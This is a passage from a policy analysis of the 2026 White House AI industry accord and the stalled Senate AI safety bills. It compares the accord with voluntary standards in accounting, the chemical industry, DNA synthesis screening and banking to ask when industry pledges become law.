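*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, the president's adviser, treated it as a finished achievement. Zuckerberg also called it a start, though he had opposed the regulator that might have come next, so the phrase is weak evidence of which signatories wanted a law. Their statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time is also weak evidence, because it sets no date or condition.

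### The bill that Cruz blocked

Warner's bill would have put an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The bill had no number yet, and Warner said he had "pared down" the text as far as possible. Roll Call's summary of the bill can be compared with what the companies signed a few hours later.

| Subject | Accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Six signatories | All frontier developers |
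| Who sets the standard | Each company | The AI Safety Board |
| Government access before release | None among the four layers | At least 45 days |
| Incidents and faults | Reports to a committee of the company's board | Reports within 30 days, or 72 hours if there is an imminent threat to national security |
| Legal force | None | Enforceable standards and security controls |

The two texts overlap most on internal procedure, since the bill also required developers to have safety plans, and least on the board's 45-day access to a model before its public release. The laws in California and New York follow the same pattern.

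Senator Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, asked whether companies heading for the largest share sales in history would put safety ahead of their share price. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also said that federal standards had to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and that Congress shouldn't legislate hastily while the country was racing China.

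Roll Call's account doesn't show Cruz citing a pledge or claiming that companies were already doing enough. His wish for judges does resemble the court procedure in the draft bill that Anthropic was showing to congressional offices that autumn. The company may have influenced him, or it may have written what it thought he would accept. Either way, any influence it had would have come through a draft statute, not the accord.

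### Negotiations that were already failing

Cruz had been working on a different bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It was more likely to pass than Warner's because Cruz chaired the relevant committee and the Republican majority leader, John Thune, was involved. In mid-September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, allowed the federal government to block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws.

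A few days earlier, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, had called the bill the most likely means of action that year, but reported that the two sides disagreed about how far to go. By the early morning of 29 September, the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that he was frustrated and that "any markup would have to be during a lame duck", the session between the November election and the start of the new Congress. At a markup, a committee amends a bill and votes on it.

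So the accord cannot explain why the Senate failed to act before the election unless senators slowed down in expectation of it, and no public testimony supports that. The press had reported the date of the White House meeting five days ahead, so the Senate had warning, but the disagreements began before that report.

### Overriding the states

Cruz's complaint about a patchwork is part of a longer dispute over federal preemption. Since 2025, Republican leaders and the White House have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. Their attempts varied widely in what they offered in place of those laws.

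| Date | Attempt | What would have replaced state rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, in a House budget bill | Nothing | The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1 |
| July 2025 | The White House's AI Action Plan | Nothing, but states with burdensome rules could lose federal funding | Became administration policy |
| December 2025 | Executive order on state AI laws | A national standard that Congress had yet to write | Agencies can sue states or withhold funds |
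| March 2026 | White House proposals for a federal law | Existing regulators and standards led by industry | No law by early December |
| September 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft | A duty of care and a power to block models | Talks stalled |

The 2025 ban failed so badly because it offered Republican senators nothing in return for giving up state laws they wanted to protect, on matters such as children's safety and the use of musicians' voices. In *Winning the Race* (2025), published three weeks after the vote, the U.S. federal government used funding instead of a ban. It told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding certain funds, but also promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws.

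The executive order of December 2025 set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so a developer in California still had to obey the state's statute unless a court or Congress intervened.

The proposals that the White House (2026) sent to Congress in March came closest to making voluntary standards an official substitute for law. The administration wanted Congress to override burdensome state laws and rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards rather than create a new AI regulator. OpenAI had asked the White House for something similar a year earlier.

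The later Senate draft proposed a different exchange. States would have lost their AI laws, but developers would have had legal duties to the federal government. The bill by Representatives Obernolte and Lori Trahan also combined preemption with a federal statute. For legislators who care about safety, the value of any such bargain depends mainly on whether the federal duties are as strong as the state ones and whether anyone can enforce them.

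The March proposals show that the administration already preferred industry standards to a new regulator six months before the accord was signed. Its interest in a FINRA-style body in July looks like a departure from that view, and the accord looks like a return to it. Given that preference, the administration might well have blocked a safety bill even if no company had signed anything.

### How the accord may still have mattered

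Maxwell and colleagues' theory predicts that a successful pledge will quieten the people who want a law, but the accord did not quieten them. Outside experts criticised its vague language on the day it appeared, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for mandatory testing in a newspaper article that same day. Two days later, Belmore reported that Warner had promised to keep pushing his bill.

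A pledge can also influence a legislator who has the power to block a bill and must justify using it. Suppose that after a summer of AI incidents, doing nothing would do a member of Congress 30 units of political damage through lost support at home, while backing a safety law would do 20 through trouble with donors and party leaders. The member backs the law. An accord that lets the member tell voters that the companies have taken responsibility might reduce the damage from doing nothing to 10, and the member would then prefer to wait. The accord can have this effect without satisfying a single campaigner, as long as it sounds respectable.

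House Speaker Mike Johnson's conduct fits this account. When asked about legislation on 29 September, he did not commit to writing any and instead praised the companies' "robust internal controls". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vance presented working with companies as the administration's preferred alternative to regulating them. Showing displacement requires testimony about motives, and these statements come close to that.

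They still fall short of proof. According to Duball, Johnson gave other reasons for not legislating: fast technical change had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete, and consensus was "elusive". Trump had promised that morning, before anyone signed, that the government would not support guardrails. In the terms of the example, backing a law may have hurt these politicians by 50 all along. In that case, they would have refused even when doing nothing hurt them by 30, and the accord merely gave them something better to say.

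The accord could have swayed members for whom the choice was closer, but they haven't had to take a public position. Warner's request for unanimous consent involved no recorded vote, and the Cruz–Klobuchar bill never reached a committee. A vote on either bill, in the lame-duck session or the new Congress, would be better evidence of the accord's effect, particularly if members who had earlier supported mandatory testing cited the accord as a reason to wait.

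### Signatories that kept asking

Some of the six companies kept asking for regulation after they signed, which one would not expect if they had signed to avoid it. Anthropic was still showing its draft bill to Congress in October, and by 30 November Amodei wanted the government to have the power to block training. OpenAI asked that same day for shared limits on capability, though without a role for government. VandeHei and Allen counted eleven weeks from Amodei's first essay to the beginning of December with "no new laws, no real enforcement".

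That is good evidence against a single industry plan to forestall legislation, but weaker evidence that the accord had no such effect, because the signatories wanted different things. Meta and Nvidia had opposed a new regulator in the summer, and a voluntary text was probably close to the most they would accept. Anthropic accepted it but wanted more. A text that both sides could sign was bound to be weak, and their shared signatures allowed the White House to present the industry as united. Huang described the developers as "moving together as one", although they disagreed about almost everything outside the accord.

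Anthropic could have refused to sign, which would have avoided complicating its argument for a law. But the other five companies would presumably have signed anyway, and Anthropic was already on bad terms with the administration. Signing gave it some standing to point out later that the companies had agreed to outside audits and that the government could now require them.

The accord does not override state law, so its signatories remain subject to California's SB 53 and will be subject to New York's RAISE Act from January 2027. Its promises can therefore become enforceable through state law. For example, if Meta included the outside auditor in the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to follow, then dismissed the auditor without amending the framework, California could seek a penalty, although the federal government could not.

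Preemption would close that route. If Congress replaced the state laws with a strict federal statute, developers would answer to a different authority. If it overrode them and relied on the accord or on industry standards, as the March proposals would largely allow, companies would lose existing legal duties and be left with non-binding promises. That would displace law much more clearly than anything that happened on 29 September.

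## What happened in other industries

The White House accord is too recent to show whether such pledges usually lead to legislation or replace it. Other industries began writing voluntary rules decades ago, with very different results. Europe made a private committee's accounting rules compulsory, while the American chemical industry's safety programme stayed private. Leading suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders voluntarily and have long asked for a law requiring their rivals to do the same. In finance, public officials wrote the international standards themselves.

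### Accounting rules that Europe made compulsory

A company's reported profit once depended heavily on which country's accounting rules it used. When the carmaker Daimler-Benz listed its shares in New York in 1993, it had to publish its results under both German and American rules. That year it reported a profit of 615 million marks under the German rules and a loss of about 1.8 billion marks under the American ones.

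In 1973, as investment across borders grew, professional accounting bodies from nine countries founded the International Accounting Standards Committee in London. No disaster prompted them, and no government was a member. The committee's early standards often allowed several ways of treating the same item. This made them easy for every country to accept but of little use for comparing companies. The committee removed many of these options in the 1990s, while trying to persuade securities regulators to recognise its standards. The prospect of official recognition probably made the private standards stricter.

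The International Accounting Standards Board took over from the committee in 2001. A year later the EU passed a regulation requiring about 7,000 listed companies to use the international standards in their group accounts from 2005. The European Commission had proposed the regulation in February 2001, months before the American energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, so the scandal can't explain the proposal. It did discredit the American accounting rules, which were the main alternative.

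The EU kept some control through endorsement. A new standard has no legal force there until the Commission adopts it by regulation. An advisory group first assesses the text, and member state representatives vote on it. The European Parliament and the Council can then object. The standard must be compatible with a true and fair view of a company's finances, serve the European public good, and produce information that is understandable, relevant, reliable and comparable. The EU can reject a standard, delay it or leave out passages, but it doesn't normally write its own replacement.

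In 2004, after European banks objected to a standard on financial instruments, the EU adopted it without some of its provisions. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, European leaders wanted to let banks stop revaluing certain assets at collapsing market prices. The board changed its standard within days, without its usual consultation, under threat that the EU would otherwise change the rules itself. Endorsement thus gave European governments influence over a standard that companies in many other countries also used.

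Legislation made the international accounting standards mandatory where they had been optional and made national authorities responsible for enforcing them, but left most of the private board's text unchanged. The United States, by contrast, still requires American companies to use American rules, though since 2007 it has accepted accounts prepared under the international standards from foreign companies.

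### Chemicals after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, as King and Lenox reported in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Most people didn't distinguish between companies, so an accident at a careless company also hurt manufacturers that had been careful.

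The industry's American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989, following a Canadian example. It consisted of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, and every member had to take part. The code on pollution required "ongoing reduction" of waste but didn't specify how much. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. At the time of the study, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements. King and Lenox attributed the lack of penalties partly to antitrust law, which would limit SAFA too.

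King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution, using data on the toxic releases that American factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. The programme included 130 of these companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and the rest were the comparison group. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and compared that with its actual emissions.

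Members polluted more than similar non-members when the programme began, and afterwards they improved more slowly relative to their sectors. When the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that membership did not speed up improvement, since the results do not establish that it made companies worse.

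The same study also found that non-members' yearly rate of emissions reduction rose by about 11 percentage points from 1990, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggested that the programme may have turned public attention towards companies outside it. Membership may also have worked as a "smoke screen" by making careless companies look careful. A less damning possibility is that members reported their emissions more fully at the start.

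The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. A member's own falling emissions would therefore have been misleading evidence that the programme worked, which is clear only from comparing members with non-members.

Responsible Care was prompted by the Bhopal disaster, which was an accident rather than everyday pollution. Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran later estimated that the programme had substantially reduced accidents at members' plants. If so, it did better on the danger that had prompted it than on everyday pollution. An accident also costs a company more than everyday pollution does, so members had their own reasons to prevent accidents.

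Congress legislated without waiting for the industry or copying its codes. In 1986, three years before Responsible Care started in the United States, it required companies to disclose their toxic releases. King and Lenox drew their data from these disclosures. Amendments to the Clean Air Act in 1990 led to compulsory rules on preventing chemical accidents. Responsible Care continued alongside these laws as a private programme.

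By 2002 the trade association had replaced the old codes with a management system and added a security programme with outside verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). It later made outside certification of the management system a condition of membership. An auditor could then catch a company that only pretended to adopt the required procedures. But as with ISO/IEC 42001, a company that set itself an easy target could still earn a genuine certificate. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, so they can't show whether certification reduced pollution.

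In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King wrote that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members. The nuclear industry had outside checks and a strong regulator. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations twice sent the federal regulator its assessments of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. There were also fewer nuclear operators than chemical companies, and they competed less with one another, so the regulator may not fully explain the industry's success at self-regulation.

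Responsible Care spread to many countries, but its requirements varied between them. *Voluntary Codes* describes the Canadian, American and Australian versions as more rigorous than many others. In many countries a company could join the chemical industry association without taking part in the programme.

### DNA suppliers that asked for a law

Laboratories can order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. In 2002 scientists showed that they could make poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and in 2006 a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly checking the buyer. Nobody was hurt, but both cases showed how someone might obtain a pathogen without a sample of it.

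In gene synthesis, companies acted before the US government did. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private developers wrote screening software in the mid-2000s. In 2009 leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a shared protocol. Under it, members compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences, check that the customer is legitimate, investigate suspicious orders and keep records. The common rules also made it harder for customers to buy from one member after another had refused them.

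The US Department of Health and Human Services issued its first guidance, also voluntary, in October 2010. The consortium attracted members outside the United States, including BGI, a large Chinese supplier, which gave it a wider reach than the Frontier Model Forum, which has no Chinese member. *A perspective and demonstration of an approach to screening synthetic nucleic acid* notes that in 2024 the consortium updated its protocol and ISO published a standard that covers sequence screening.

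Suppliers outside the consortium could still ignore this. A supplier that pays experts to review suspicious orders has higher costs than one that ships them without review. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) cited tests in which several American companies sent fragments of dangerous viruses to home addresses without asking about the buyer. It also quoted Emily Leproust, head of the supplier Twist Bioscience, as saying that most suppliers were good actors but some were not. Twist and other leading suppliers have backed compulsory screening, which would impose similar costs on their less careful rivals.

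In 2024 the Biden administration made screening a condition of federal research funding. President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, with a deadline of 90 days. The new policy appeared on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it works:

- Researchers with federal funding for life sciences may buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers.
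- Certified suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, with software that NIST has verified.
- Suppliers also have to check who their customers are, tell the authorities about suspicious orders, and store their records for eight years or longer.
- A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

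The policy comes fully into force in October 2027. It adds official testing and penalties to a practice that companies developed themselves, so it is a good example of a voluntary standard becoming stricter when a government adopts it. But it doesn't apply to privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of American research on human pathogens receives no federal money.

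王 (2026) reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that biosecurity experts welcomed the change but found other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried that buyers could avoid screening by splitting their orders into very short pieces. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use. NIST also has to do much of the work without enough funding.

As of early December 2026, no country appears to have a law in force that requires every supplier of synthetic DNA to screen its orders. California has a narrower law on purchases by its public universities. The universities help buyers comply with the resulting guidance by listing suppliers that meet the industry consortium's criteria, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*. These criteria therefore directly influence public purchasing.

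In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) compared other governments' plans. The EU is considering compulsory screening with fines of up to 5% of global revenue, but does not expect to adopt the law until 2027. New Zealand's bill has stalled because of a dispute over its rules on genetic modification. Britain has had voluntary guidance since 2024. In August, The Star reported that ministers were considering legislation (*UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*, 2026).

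Bipartisan bills before Congress would also cover private buyers, and in June scientists and former White House officials used GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) to call for compulsory screening. Seventeen years after the industry agreed on its protocol, no such bill has become law. The protocol may have made the problem seem less urgent, as the theory of displacement would predict. But the companies weren't using it to avoid regulation, because many were asking for a law. Other explanations for Congress's inaction include the lack of an attack, a change of administration and the few bills it passes on any subject.

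A federal law would also affect suppliers abroad, because American buyers account for some 30% to 40% of worldwide purchases. A Chinese supplier that wanted to keep its American customers would have to screen their orders. The law might also put some smaller suppliers at a disadvantage. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large companies can afford compliance more easily, and suggest developing the market for independent screening services so that small suppliers don't have to build their own systems.

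### Financial standards written by officials

Central bank governors founded the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision at the end of 1974, although a Brookings commentary on the G7's talks with AI executives dates its creation to after the 2008 financial crisis. Earlier in 1974, the failure of a German bank, Herstatt, had left banks in other countries waiting for payments that never arrived. The committee's members are central banks and supervisors, not commercial banks.

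The committee's first capital standard followed in 1988. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses, mainly its shareholders' money. The standard required capital equal to at least 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. Ordinary loans to companies counted in full, so a bank with $100 million of them needed $8 million of capital. Home mortgages counted at half their value, so a bank needed $4 million of capital for $100 million of mortgages.

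Many American and British banks had an interest in such a rule because they believed Japanese competitors gained business by holding less capital. A country that raised its requirements alone would have put its banks at a disadvantage, and AI developers give a similar reason for wanting common limits. The standard had no legal force, but supervisors in the participating countries put it into binding national rules over the next few years. More than 100 countries eventually adopted it in some form.

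The committee's 2004 revision is a warning for AI. It let large banks estimate risk with their own models, which banks had argued were more accurate than the official weights. Banks could then reduce the capital they needed by producing lower estimates. The committee tightened the standards after the 2008 crisis, and in 2017 it agreed to limit how much internal models could lower a bank's capital requirement. Once this limit is fully in force, a bank will have to use $72.5 billion for its risk-weighted assets if its own model gives $60 billion and the standard method gives $100 billion. The AI laws in California and New York let developers set their own thresholds and have no comparable limit.

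National legislators can also depart from the Basel text. In 2014 the committee judged the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant" with its standard, but it could not make the EU change them.

The Financial Action Task Force can put stronger pressure on governments. The G7 set it up in 1989 out of concern about drug money in the banking system, and it published 40 recommendations the following year. The recommendations are not a treaty, but countries turn them into national law, for example by making banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and then assess one another's progress. The task force publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses, and banks elsewhere may treat customers from those countries with more suspicion or refuse their business.

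Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund that being put on the milder "grey list" reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The threat of such a loss gives even a reluctant parliament a strong reason to pass the required laws. But the police and courts may not use them, and the task force has often found countries whose laws look much better than their results.

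Brookings argues that an international AI standard needs comparable enforcement. Controlling access to advanced chips might give governments similar leverage, since few countries can make them. But the United States has used its chip controls mainly against strategic rivals, not to enforce a safety standard that other countries helped to write.

### What made adoption more likely

The table compares the four cases, with AI added, on conditions that could explain why some voluntary standards became law.

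| Case | Triggering disaster | Public body able to adopt the text | Measurable requirements | Firms gain from binding rivals | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting | None | Yes, in the EU | Yes | Partly | Compulsory for listed companies in the EU |
| Responsible Care | Bhopal | Yes, but agencies wrote their own rules | Few | Partly | Private programme |
| Gene synthesis | None, only warnings | Funding agencies only | Mostly | Yes | Condition of US research funding |
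| Basel Committee and FATF | Bank failure for Basel; none for FATF | Yes | Yes for Basel; partly for FATF | Yes for some banks | Binding through national law |
| Frontier AI | Serious incidents, no mass casualties | Yes in the EU; limited in US states; none federally | Some | Some want it, others oppose it | Binding in part in the EU and California; New York's law starts in January 2027 |

A disaster was neither necessary nor sufficient for governments to adopt an industry's text. They adopted the accounting industry's text without one, while the worst disaster in the table led Congress to write its own laws. An AI accident could likewise lead to a statute that draws little from SAFA or the Frontier Model Forum.

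The DNA suppliers found that the wishes of leading companies were not enough either. AI companies don't even agree on whether they want a federal regulator.

Existing legal powers seem to have mattered more. Bank supervisors could put much of the Basel standard into rules without waiting for a new statute for each update. The EU needed one regulation on accounting and could then endorse each new standard under it. The White House could make DNA screening a condition of research grants on its own authority, but extending it to private buyers would take an act of Congress. For frontier AI, the European Commission can already enforce the AI Act, and New York's regulator will be able to add requirements once the RAISE Act takes effect. No US federal agency has a general power to make a frontier safety standard compulsory, so the administration may find it easier to write one into government contracts.

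The difficulty of measuring compliance helps explain why legal powers alone did not bring Responsible Care into law. An inspector can check a capital ratio, or whether a supplier screened an order, but "ongoing reduction" is hard to enforce without first deciding how much reduction is enough. Some AI duties are already specific, such as New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but most limits on dangerous capabilities still depend on thresholds that developers choose.

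This comparison can suggest explanations but can't establish them. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, but the table has only four older cases, chosen because their results differed. Anyone who rates the conditions after learning the results will also tend to find a pattern. Earlier government supervision could explain the results almost as well. Governments already supervised banks and company accounts closely, so they were used to making rules for those industries and had staff who understood the standards. Separating this explanation from the four conditions would take a much larger sample, including the many voluntary schemes that disappeared without anyone studying them.
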